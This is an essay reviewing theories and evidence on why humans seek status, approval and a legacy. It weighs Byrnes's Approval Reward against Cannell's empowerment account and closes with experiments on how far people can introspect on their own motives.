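Some of the link between respect and well-being could exist because cheerful people may earn more respect. One experiment partly addresses this problem. People imagined talking to someone who was either highly respected or barely respected, which made them feel lower or higher in status by comparison, and those who felt higher reported greater well-being. But even a motive that meets all four conditions need not be a primary reward. Anderson and colleagues focus on whether people want status only because they want to belong. People might instead want it because it brings influence, or because they enjoy approval.

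Status seems to have helped men reproduce. In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of 33 nonindustrial societies. Their measures of status were physical strength, hunting ability, wealth and political influence, and their measures of reproductive success included mating success and surviving children. The average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.80 in other primates. That accounts for only about 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success, but selection can act on small differences over many generations.

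The correlation didn't differ significantly between foragers and farmers, or between measures of status. A University of Utah lecture (2020) infers that whatever a culture values in men is worth striving for. The economists' models favour an inborn reward in this situation, where being admired helped in every generation but the way to become admired varied by place and changed over time. The lecture adds that high-status people probably don't have more children in modern industrial societies, where birth control and legally enforced monogamy may have broken the link.

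Praise also affects parts of the brain involved in reward. In 2008, Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people while they won money in a card game and, in another session, while they read descriptions of themselves that they believed strangers had written. Winnings and favourable descriptions increased activity in overlapping parts of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. This suggests that the brain processes praise and money in similar ways. It doesn't show that praise is a primary reward, since money produces the same response and people learn to value money.

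### A concept as a target

In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre, who writes about AI safety, presents status as a counterexample to the common view that genes can only make people want things close to the senses, such as sugar or orgasms.

Sexual attraction fits this account. A man who learns that a woman is infertile usually finds her no less attractive, because he was responding to her appearance. But Tyre can't list sights and sounds that people want instead of status itself. The markers of status vary between subcultures and change constantly, yet people identify the current ones and make decades-long plans around them, in careers that no ancestor could have imagined. They also compete for reputation on internet forums without ever seeing one another's faces. He concludes that evolution can sometimes make an abstract concept into a long-term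 goal that people pursue with their full intelligence.

Tyre later called his original post badly written and restated its claim more narrowly. He accepts that evolution didn't make people want inclusive fitness, but argues that the abstractness of fitness can't be the whole reason, since status is abstract too.

In a discussion of the post, Byrnes asked whether any single concept is involved. Suppose Bob wants to sit at the popular table at lunch, and at dinner he dreams of being a film star. An observer can describe both as seeking status, but Bob may never have connected them, even unconsciously. Byrnes compared him to a caveman whose culture regards eating meat and eating vegetables as unrelated activities. The caveman would still plan skilfully to get both without any concept of eating, as long as something in his brain marked each prospect as good. Tyre replied that he still suspects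 there is a concept, because people seek prestige in such varied forms. But a single reward that favours both the popular table and stardom would produce the same pattern without one.

### Why genes can't point to a concept

Byrnes's more general reason for doubting that status itself could be rewarding from birth is the symbol grounding problem, which also affects how people recognise siblings. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes a person's knowledge as a vast number of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". One of those patterns may represent being admired, but which one depends on the person's life, so genes can't single it out.

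Learning that one classmate finds you attractive can be thrilling, while learning the same about another leaves you indifferent. Both involve the same kinds of information in the same regions of the brain, so genes can't produce the different reactions by specifying only a rough location in the cortex. The steering regions somehow respond differently to the two pieces of news, although they have no concept of either classmate.

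Tyre's claim therefore needs a mechanism. A person can learn the concept of status and come to value status, as people do with money, but Byrnes objects to the idea that genes select that concept in advance. He thinks they can reward something simpler, a sign that another person feels good, and that this reward usually leads people to want status.

### A circuit for approval

Byrnes calls this simpler reward *Approval Reward*. It makes people feel good when they believe that someone who matters to them thinks well of them, and bad when they believe the opposite. His account of how genes could build it begins with inborn detectors for faces, voices and human movement. When a woman's boss walks into her office, these detectors turn on a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means, in effect, "I am thinking about a person". Predictors like the one in Byrnes's spider example learn which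 thoughts accompany it, so the signal can later come on when she only thinks of her boss.

The detectors also direct her attention to her boss and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own bodily feelings. Her cortex normally uses its concepts of pleasure, stress and pain to describe her own state. Without input from her body, it activates whichever of these concepts fits her other thoughts, which are about her boss. If her boss is smiling, it activates the concept of pleasure.

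The steering regions still have to recognise that concept. Byrnes proposes that they use a predictor that has learned, over years of her own feelings, which patterns in her cortex accompany real pleasure. It now responds to the same patterns when they describe her boss. If it also learned at these moments, it would gradually stop responding to her boss's pleasure, because that brings her no pleasure of her own. Byrnes therefore supposes that it learns only while her attention is on her own body.

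The steering regions now have two pieces of information: she is thinking about a person, and the predictor reports pleasure. Together these mean that the other person seems pleased. A further inborn signal, which marks people as friends or enemies, determines whether that is good or bad news. Her level of arousal, which reflects how important the encounter feels, determines how much it matters. As a simplified formula,

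reward = f × a × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, a is arousal, and f is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Suppose that her boss and her neighbour are both friendly (f = 0.5) and equally pleased (p = 0.8), but arousal is 0.9 with her boss and only 0.2 with her neighbour. Her boss's pleasure is then worth 0.36 and her neighbour's 0.08. If her boss were an enemy, the same smile would be worth −0.36.

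So far this explains why she likes other people to be happy, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. He thinks the same circuit also makes her want admiration. It is most active when someone makes eye contact with her or walks up and says hello, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about *her*. The pleasure her brain rewards is therefore usually other people's pleasure while they are thinking about her, and she learns to seek more of it.

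Byrnes once thought that people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks they want it from anyone whose opinion makes an encounter feel important, which would explain the appeal of praise from a boss one finds mediocre. This also fits his observation that his nine-year-old worked tirelessly to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. For dominance, Byrnes suggests a parallel circuit that rewards signs of fear or submission in others.

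Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, but he calls the particular circuits speculative and probably oversimplified. The neurons for the friend-or-enemy signal are hypothetical, and he isn't sure which part of the hypothalamus to search for them. To look for the "thinking about a person" signal, he proposes finding the brain's inborn face detector and studying the cells it connects to.

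The theory is also flexible enough to fit many observations. If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for admiration, one might expect people with a lot of one to have a lot of the other. Byrnes's impression is that they often don't, which he explains by differences in when the circuit fires. On his account, someone who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact will learn to want admiration more than she learns compassion. He predicts that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal will show this pattern, but he hasn't checked.

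### Influence over the future

Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, needs no special reward for approval. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that reproduction is too far in the future for a child's brain to plan for, so evolution gave people a more immediate goal that helps with almost everything, which is keeping their options open. The technical term is *empowerment*, and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines it as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts. One version is

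E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the result of every action is completely predictable, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

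A woman who can bring about four outcomes on her own has an empowerment of 2 bits. If two colleagues respect her enough to carry out any of four requests each, she can bring about 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 outcomes, or 6 bits. Cannell thinks that children learn to control their limbs, then find that much of what happens to them depends on what their parents believe and want, so they try to influence that too. Wanting status continues the same process.

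This account largely avoids the symbol grounding problem. The formula counts reachable futures regardless of what they contain, so genes wouldn't have to identify a concept of status or even a smile. However, the brain would have to compute something like E. Cannell accepts that E can't be computed exactly over long periods and that brains must approximate it. He also describes a flaw in the simple version of the formula. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the formula counts that money as practically yours, although you have no way of finding the sequence.

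Byrnes disagrees with Cannell about which motive comes first. He argues that if people wanted status only because it is useful, it would be odd for some to care about it so much more than others, and for the difference to be partly genetic. Cannell answers that genes could affect more general settings, such as how much weight a child's brain gives to curiosity compared with control, and that differences in status-seeking would result from those settings. Heritability is not enough to choose between these explanations, because it doesn't show which mechanism the genes affect.

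Approval that brings no influence is a better test. A dying woman may be delighted to hear from a former teacher that her work was excellent, though she has few options left. Cannell could say that she learned to value praise when it was useful and still does. But learned values should fade when what they predict stops arriving, so he should expect the pleasure of useless praise to wear off with repetition. On Byrnes's account, praise from someone important should stay rewarding.

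### Drawing the target around the arrow

Tyre's critics argue that "status" is too vague to explain anything. If a man spends the evening with friends, one can say that he gained status among them, and if he stays at work, one can say that he was after a promotion. One defender of the idea replied that most of the things a person could do on a given evening would lower her standing or leave it unchanged, and the theory predicts that she will tend to choose one of the few that raise it. This is a real prediction only if someone can say in advance which actions those are.

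Tyre himself had raised a deeper version of this worry. Perhaps the desire for status seems to have survived the move to modern life only because people use the word "status" for whichever parts of the ancestral desire survived. One reply to Tyre argues that if human genes had led people to seek something slightly different, we would have called that status instead. Grooming marks rank in some primates, but learning this doesn't make anyone want to be groomed. Another reply says Tyre has shown that people use their understanding of the world to plan for status, but not that all their plans serve one purpose, or that the purpose matches a target anyone could define independently.

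Anderson and colleagues' definition partly meets this demand, because researchers can ask the members of a group whom they respect. They could then look for people who pursue something that feels like status but brings no respect. The economist Robin Hanson, in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, suggests that much of modern life results from the particular way evolution encoded the detection of relative status. He compares this to recognising water by its smell, which would lead people to drink other liquids that smelled the same. Byrnes offers a possible example in his reply to Tyre, where he says people might become addicted to digital companions that flatter them. A chatbot's praise doesn't raise anyone's standing, so a craving for it would suggest that the brain rewards apparent approval rather than status.

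### Online reputation

Forum points are Tyre's strongest example because they involve no faces or voices. Byrnes replies that the reward starts with people in the room and then spreads to situations that the brain treats as similar, just as fear of a visible spider spreads to one behind the sofa. On this account, an upvote is similar enough to a smile because it means that somebody liked what she wrote. In 2016, Lauren Sherman and colleagues scanned teenagers while they looked at their own photographs with made-up counts of "likes". Higher counts produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. So a number on a screen can engage this system, but the study doesn't show whether the teenagers took the number as a sign of approval, rank or influence.

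Cannell can point out that a respected member has some influence over what a forum discusses. He also regards video games as superstimuli for empowerment, and a rising score might work the same way. That seems less convincing for people who care about points on a forum they never use for anything else.

An experiment could separate these accounts by giving some forum members a warm private message from a person they admire, and others a rise in the rankings that nobody comments on. Approval Reward predicts that the message will be more rewarding. If members want rank itself, the rise should be more rewarding. If they want influence, they should care mainly about whether either one brings them more readers.

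### Fandom

Fans spend time and money on singers and athletes who don't know that they exist. One of Tyre's critics uses this as a counterexample to the status theory, since it does little for the fan's own status. Supporters of the theory often reply that people also gain status by association. In 1976, Robert Cialdini and colleagues reported that students at seven American universities wore more clothing with their university's name or colours on the Monday after its football team won. The students seem to have been trying to share in the team's status, but status by association doesn't explain a fan who listens to a singer alone and tells nobody. Stretching the theory to cover that fan would confirm the critics' complaint.

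Byrnes's circuit explains the solitary fan more easily. She regards the singer as a friend and finds her exciting, so f and a are both high, and the singer's joy at winning an award is rewarding in itself. This Sympathy Reward doesn't depend on the fan's rank. Empowerment explains very little here, because the fan gains no control over anything. Cannell's theory can still accommodate the case because it allows for separate mechanisms of love and empathy, but those mechanisms would have to provide the whole explanation.

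### Defying the group

Some people stand up for a principle even when everyone around them will despise them for it. If Tyre is right that status is a major goal, these people must be giving up status for something else or seeking it from a different group. Cannell's account has a similar difficulty, since making enemies usually reduces a person's options.

Byrnes's explanation is that people can get Approval Reward by imagining an audience. A whistleblower may feel proud when she imagines how her late grandmother, or a character in a novel, would see her. The reward is weaker than real praise but available at any moment, and Byrnes guesses that people may do this thousands of times a day. A moral principle could therefore begin with the approval of others and later lead someone to defy the people around her.

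Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are consistent with this. People judged the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. That person's agreement may have made up for the disapproval of the rest. But it was also evidence that the majority was wrong, so it would have swayed even someone who cared only about being accurate.

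The weakness of Byrnes's account is that it allows the imagined audience to be so faint that the person doesn't notice it. A dissenter can't refute the account by saying that she wasn't thinking of anyone, so it starts to become as hard to disprove as the looser explanations based on "status".

Enforcing a norm is also harder to explain by a desire for approval than obeying one. If nobody had ever punished people for breaking harmless rules, nobody would expect to be admired for punishing them, so the practice could not start. When a reader raised this objection, Byrnes suggested that it started with ordinary anger at people who get in one's way. Observers learned that anger shows what a person cares about, and people could then win approval by getting angry on behalf of values their friends shared. He admitted he hadn't worked out how the first step happens.

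Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival explanation, in which people have dedicated mechanisms for learning local rules, following them and punishing those who don't. On that view, a dissenter may simply be following a rule she absorbed earlier, with no audience in mind. The two explanations imply different outcomes if everyone she had ever admired came to reject her principle. Her motivation should weaken if it came from their approval, but persist if she had fully absorbed the rule.

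## Social legacy: a motive whose payoff comes after death

The novelist Stendhal, who died in 1842, had few readers and no known children. He compared writing to buying a lottery ticket whose first prize was to be read in 1935. A person can't receive a reward after death, which is a problem for the strong claim that ambitions like his come from an inborn reward for legacy.

Fox, Tost and Wade-Benzoni (2010) define a legacy as a lasting meaning attached to a person's identity and shown in her effect on others after her death. Leaving a legacy differs from leaving descendants. Stendhal's legacy is his novels, and a sperm donor may have dozens of children who never learn his name. Legacy also differs from status, which depends on the respect of one's contemporaries.

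The desire to leave a legacy may include two wishes. In the interview *Stylianos Syropoulos on legacy motivations* (Vail, 2022), the psychologist separates wanting a lasting reputation from wanting a lasting impact. His questionnaire measures the first with statements like "I don't want my name to be forgotten after my death" and the second with ones like "It is important to me that my actions help future people." Someone who gives anonymously to a hospital could agree with the second but not the first.

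### Aarssen's legacy drive

The biologist Lonnie Aarssen has made the fullest case that selection built a legacy drive. *Darwinism and Meaning* (2010) argues that the human ability to plan far ahead let our ancestors foresee their own deaths. Some of them found this distressing and wanted to leave something behind. Children seemed a good way to do it, because parents could hope to pass on their beliefs and values. Aarssen calls this *memetic* legacy, after Richard Dawkins's word "meme" for an idea that spreads by copying. Parents who had children for this reason also passed on their genes, so on this account people who dreaded leaving nothing behind had more descendants than people who didn't mind.

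Parents who hope to pass on their ideas through their children usually fail, since children tend to pick up more from their peers than from their parents. Aarssen thinks this makes no difference to selection as long as people keep trying. A father who wants his son to carry on his ideas may be disappointed, but he has still passed on his genes.

Aarssen also uses the drive to explain why many people now have no children. If people want to leave something of themselves, a book or a discovery may satisfy them as well as a child would. Aarssen and Altman (2012), in *Fertility Preference Inversely Related to 'Legacy Drive' in Women*, argue that men were long able to pursue both children and achievement because they controlled women's fertility and left them the work of raising children. Women who now control their own fertility have to divide their time between the two, and some choose achievement.

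To test this, Aarssen and Altman surveyed 351 men and 764 women at a Canadian university. Women who cared more about fame wanted slightly fewer children (a correlation of −0.10), as did women who cared more about making discoveries (−0.16). Among men, neither goal was related to the number of children they wanted. The correlations are weak, and the survey didn't ask about being remembered after death, so women who wanted fame may have wanted it while alive. The difference between the sexes could also arise without a legacy drive if women expect children to take more time from their careers than men do.

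The evolutionary argument also has a problem. Aarssen and Altman say that for most of history women had little choice about having children, so their wishes can't have had much effect on how many they had. They also suggest that men's reproductive success depended far more on their sex drive than on wanting a legacy. Selection would then have favored the desire for a legacy only weakly. Before contraception, people who enjoyed sex and looked after their babies would have had descendants without thinking about posterity.

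Selection could instead have favoured concern for legacy because a dead person's reputation affects her surviving relatives. Some experimental evidence suggests that a bad legacy harms relatives' chances of finding a mate. Relatives count towards inclusive fitness, so this explanation doesn't require a fear of death. But it better explains why people care what the neighbours will say about their family for a generation or so than why someone would wish for readers in 1935.

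### Fear of death

Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986, also begins with the knowledge that we will die. It holds that people control the resulting fear by upholding their culture's values and feeling that they live up to them. A culture will outlast its members, so contributing to it offers symbolic immortality. On this view, people want a legacy because it makes death less frightening.

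People normally care less about others who are distant in time. *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future* (Wade-Benzoni, 2006) used the theory to predict that someone who has just thought about death should be more generous to future generations than to needy people alive today. *It's only a matter of time* (Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2012) supported this prediction with experiments in which reminders of death reversed the usual tendency to allocate less to people in the future. According to Herbert's *Legacy in Mind*, one of the experiments traced this generosity to a wish to connect with future generations. The Psychologist describes other research in which people who had thought about their own mortality were more likely to attach a signed message to a possession they were giving to charity.

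The theory's best-known effect has not held up in replications. In 1994, Greenberg and colleagues reported that Americans who had written about their own deaths more strongly preferred the author of a pro-American essay over the author of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, 2019) failed to reproduce this, with or without help from the original researchers. Across more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Supporters of the theory objected that the analysis included groups smaller than the project's own plan allowed. However, *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more studies, of 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, in which reminders of death did not make people more patriotic.

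*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed at least 643 earlier studies that tested the same hypothesis. The title refers to journals' preference for publishing experiments that work, which can produce a large literature on a small or nonexistent effect. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that the review may be the end of terror management theory.

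One part of terror management theory, that reminders of death bring death to mind, has replicated well. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) had about 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Those who wrote about death were more likely to produce death-related words afterwards, for example by completing COFF_ _ as "coffin" instead of "coffee". But the effect was strongest straight away, whereas terror management researchers had often found changes in attitudes only after a delay. They had explained the delay by supposing that people first suppress thoughts of death, which then rebound. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* argues that the new results contradict this explanation.

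None of these replications measured generosity to future generations, so they don't refute Wade-Benzoni's findings. But they make it risky to rely on those findings until someone replicates them on a similar scale.

### Essays about being remembered

Other experiments ask people about legacy directly. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) had 312 Americans answer questions about climate change and decide how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity. Half first wrote a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The essay writers gave an average of $3.34 and the others gave $2.31, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations.

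The other participants had written nothing, so perhaps any thoughtful essay would have had the same effect. *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action* (Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues, 2020) addressed this in a study of 988 American adults, in which the comparison group explained how to make scrambled eggs. Averaged over three age groups, donations were about $3.90 after the legacy essay and $3.35 after the scrambled-egg task. The legacy essay still raised donations, but the increase in dollars was only about half as large as in the earlier study.

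A third group wrote about a place they loved and how climate change might alter it, and they gave about $4.00. The legacy essay therefore raised donations no more than another essay that made people care about the environment. The legacy essay also didn't lead people to complete more word fragments with death-related words. This counts somewhat against terror management theory, since people became more generous without any sign that they were thinking about death.

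Zaval and colleagues' essay instructions mixed different motives. Among other things, they included a question about what skills or knowledge people would teach others. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson called concern for guiding the next generation *generativity*, and in 1950 he made it the main task of middle age. Dan McAdams and Ed de St. Aubin later developed a questionnaire to measure it. Koch, Bluck and colleagues (2024) similarly treat making a legacy as a developmental task that becomes more important in the second half of life. In Wickersham and colleagues' study, young adults cared slightly less about legacy than older people, but the essay worked equally well at all ages.

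Generativity, the desire to nurture and guide younger generations, can explain some of what people do for posterity without appealing to rewards after death, because much of its payoff comes while they are alive. For example, a retired violinist can hear her pupils play. Generativity is less helpful in explaining why she might want the music school named after her.

Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, tried to separate the desire for impact from the desire for reputation. They recruited 230 people in China for an anonymous game in which each player had 10 tokens to keep or put into a shared forest account. If a group of three contributed at least 15 tokens in total, the next generation of players would receive resources too. People who first wrote about the impact they wanted to have contributed 6.48 tokens on average, compared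 with 5.67 in a control group. People who wrote about how they wanted to be remembered contributed 6.01, which was not significantly more than the control group. These results suggest that thinking about reputation has less influence when nobody will find out what you did, but they don't show that impact matters more than reputation, because the two essay groups differed by less than half a token.

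In four preregistered studies with 3,656 participants, Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni (2025) found that people who reflected on how their lives would affect future generations allocated more of their wealth to charities and other collective causes, and less to their families. This would be surprising if the desire to leave a legacy had evolved because it made people invest in their children.

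### What a brain could reward

Suppose a woman pays for a public library that will open after her death. In Sutton and Barto's terms, her life is an episode that ends at some step T, and the total reward she can still expect at step t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹R_T

The sum of her rewards ends at her death, T, so nothing that happens in the library afterwards can add to it. If the building burns down a week after her funeral, the rewards she received during her life stay the same.

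She would still pay for sprinklers. If someone offered her a cheaper pill that would make her certain the library was safe, she would probably refuse it, because she wants the library to survive, not just to believe that it will. Some philosophers would say she is right to care. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* draws on their arguments that events after death can harm a person, for example by damaging her reputation, and infers that such events can also benefit her, though her brain can't learn from a benefit that comes after she dies.

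While she is alive, her brain can reward the thought of the library, much as it can respond to the thought of a spider behind the sofa. She may imagine people reading there or the speech at the opening, and perhaps half-imagine being present to enjoy it. If imagining herself there were the main appeal, believing in an afterlife should make leaving a legacy more attractive. But in one experiment, people encouraged to believe in an afterlife were no keener to leave a legacy than people discouraged from believing in one.

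The pleasant thought could be a primary reward or a learned value. Usually one can tell these apart by waiting to see whether the pleasure fades, but with legacy that may not work. Suppose that she has learned from experience to value admiration, and mistakenly expects a reward of 100 on the first step after her death. With γ at 0.9, her last moment alive has a value of 100, the moment before it 90, and the one before that 81. As she moves from 81 to 90 without receiving any reward, the prediction error is

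0 + 0.9 × 90 − 81 = 0

The same is true of every earlier step. The disappointment would come one step after she dies, so she never experiences it, and she can work towards the library for decades without learning that her brain has made a mistake.

This depends on the prospect becoming more attractive as death approaches. If its value stayed at 81, each step would bring an error of 0.9 × 81 − 81 = −8.1, and the value would fade as it does for other disappointed hopes. No one knows whether brains handle such distant prospects in either of these ways. But the example shows that a lifelong desire for posthumous fame could come entirely from learning, so its persistence is poor evidence for an inborn reward.

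### A separate reward or an extension of approval

An inborn reward for legacy would also be very hard for genes to specify. Its trigger would be the thought that people will remember you after you die, which requires concepts of death, other minds and a future without you. Children have to learn all of these. The symbol grounding problem that Byrnes raises about status is even harder here, because you can't see or hear the admiration of people who haven't been born.

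Approval Reward could explain the wish to be remembered without an additional circuit, if an imagined audience is enough to trigger it. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* includes Jesus and a cartoon character as examples of such an audience, so readers in 1935 could count too. The wish to have an impact would need a somewhat different explanation, such as Sympathy Reward for the future people one imagines helping, perhaps along with pride in being someone who helps. Legacy would then be a name for several learned desires rather than an inborn reward.

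Byrnes isn't sure how well imagined approval can sustain a motive on its own. In the same essay, he writes a debate between his optimistic and pessimistic sides, and the pessimist argues that people need occasional real approval to sustain such motives. If so, a writer who lost all contact with living admirers should gradually stop caring about posterity, whereas losing that contact shouldn't weaken a separate legacy reward.

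A cleaner test would keep the audience the same and change only when it reads the work. Norway's Future Library would be a natural setting, because authors such as Margaret Atwood have given it manuscripts that will stay unpublished until 2114. Researchers could promise writers equally large and discerning audiences, either next year or after their deaths. If the desire for a legacy is an extension of the desire for approval, writers should work at least as hard for next year's audience, which is easier to imagine and might respond to them. If legacy has a separate reward, some writers should work harder for the posthumous audience, even when they expect equal admiration from both.

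When researchers asked people to choose between a good reputation in life and a good legacy, people were split. This doesn't settle the matter, because those who chose a legacy may have pictured a larger audience. Syropoulos described a more informative finding to Vail, that people who wanted to be remembered did more for the environment when others could see it, and less when they couldn't. We would expect this of people who want approval, but it is hard to explain if they cared only about posterity.

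## How much people know about their own motives

A woman who has skipped breakfast usually knows that she wants food, and that she wants it because she is hungry. If she remembers school biology, she can also say why animals get hungry. These match the three levels in the slice of cake example: what she wants, which inborn reward led her to want it, and why selection built that reward. She can know one without the others, just as people knew they were hungry long before anyone had heard of natural selection.

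People can be mistaken about their motives even when it comes to hunger. Dickinson went looking for watermelon that his body would no longer reward him for eating. If human intestines detect sugar as those of mice do, someone who thinks she drinks cola for the taste is partly wrong.

The source of an ambition is much harder to identify. Suppose the woman is a lawyer who wants to become a partner in her firm. She certainly knows that she wants it. If a friend asks why, she may mention the money or the interesting cases, but the desire could also come from a reward for approval or from an appetite for influence, and she can't tell which just by feeling it. She is also unlikely to know why natural selection produced the reward responsible, since even researchers who agree that status is a basic motive disagree about what the brain rewards.

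Byrnes's example of Bob, who wants a seat at the popular table and dreams of being a film star, shows how little people might know about their own motives. If nothing in Bob's mind connects the two desires, as Byrnes suggests, he can't find the link by introspection and would have to infer it as an observer would, by noticing what his desires have in common. Butlin argues more generally in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that people don't perceive reward itself.

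### Four pairs of stockings

Psychologists have mostly studied simpler inferences, about why someone made a particular choice or judgement. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

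In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when someone later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight pairs like this, the expected answer rose on average from 10% to 20% of responses. The students could remember the word pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

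Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour with theories about what usually causes such behaviour. Their best evidence comes from an experiment with a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Students who read the scene without a passage about a baby's messy crib found it just as moving as those who read the passage, yet 86% of those who read the passage said that it had increased the scene's impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted almost exactly the same effect, so having read it apparently gave people no advantage over guessing.

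We can't infer from these results how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admitted that they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. They doubted that people know the causes of their own responses, but accepted that people know their own feelings and plans better than an observer does.

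*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers looked from left to right and held off choosing until the end. A shopper could know that she had compared the last pair with the earlier ones and preferred it, without knowing that the order had influenced her. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the lawyer much, because an inborn reward is also a cause. She could know every step of her deliberation about the partnership and still not know which reward made it attractive.

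Another defence of introspection depends on when people are asked. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that people could accurately report what they were attending to as they worked on a problem. They were more doubtful about people's later explanations of why they had done something, which is what Nisbett and Wilson asked for. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between the two pairs as typical of how polarised the debate over introspection had become.

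### Choosing a home

Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers inferred from the choices how much each feature had actually mattered and compared the results with the ratings. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third, which used real films.

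About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without those participants, the correlations fell only to 0.75 and 0.82. When Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 decision scientists, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic.

Participants could have got these results by remembering their choices and working out the weights from them, so Morris and colleagues paid other people to work out the weights from the same choices. These observers did noticeably worse, which suggests that the choosers had some private knowledge of how they had decided.

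But the task made introspection fairly easy. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every relevant feature was named on the screen, unlike the position of the stockings. The results are good evidence that people can know what they want and how much they want it compared with other things, but they provide little evidence about where those wants come from. Someone may correctly report that the kitchen mattered most to her without knowing whether she wanted it for cooking or for impressing her dinner guests.

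### Defending a choice you didn't make

Other experiments seem to show that people can be wrong even about what they chose. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) says that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Johansson, Hall and colleagues had started one in 2005. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face in each pair, and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

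Participants chose between faces and were then shown the one they had rejected as if it were their choice. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, they failed to point out 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall named this effect *choice blindness*. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports the same effect in Singapore, where people caught 16.9% of the swaps. Explaining a choice they hadn't made also shifted their preferences towards it for minutes, but not for days or weeks.

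People may notice a swap without reporting it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people did a computer version of the experiment with colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps when they happened. When the researchers later admitted the deception and asked which pictures they had switched, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, a common sign of surprise. Many said they had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

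The case that people notice swaps without reporting them is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. In a second experiment with 23 people, Grassi and colleagues found that participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. This could be because they hadn't noticed the others, or because strangers' faces are hard to remember.

Either way, a fluent reason is poor evidence that the speaker found it by introspection. In the first experiment, eight of the ten people who never reported a swap said that they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. But these were weak preferences between similar pictures, and people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice, so Bob would presumably notice if someone moved him from the popular table to a much worse one.

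### What people write and what they say

Since the middle of the twentieth century, some psychologists have tried to measure motives without asking people about them. In the Picture Story Exercise, people write imaginative stories about pictures of social situations, and researchers score the stories for themes of achievement, affiliation and power. The scores are supposed to measure *implicit* motives, which are spontaneous tendencies to take pleasure in certain kinds of situations. *Explicit* motives are those people attribute to themselves, and *The Achievement Motive in the Brain* describes them as strongly shaped by personal ideals, social norms and other people's expectations. The international surveys on family, status and finding a partner measured explicit motives.

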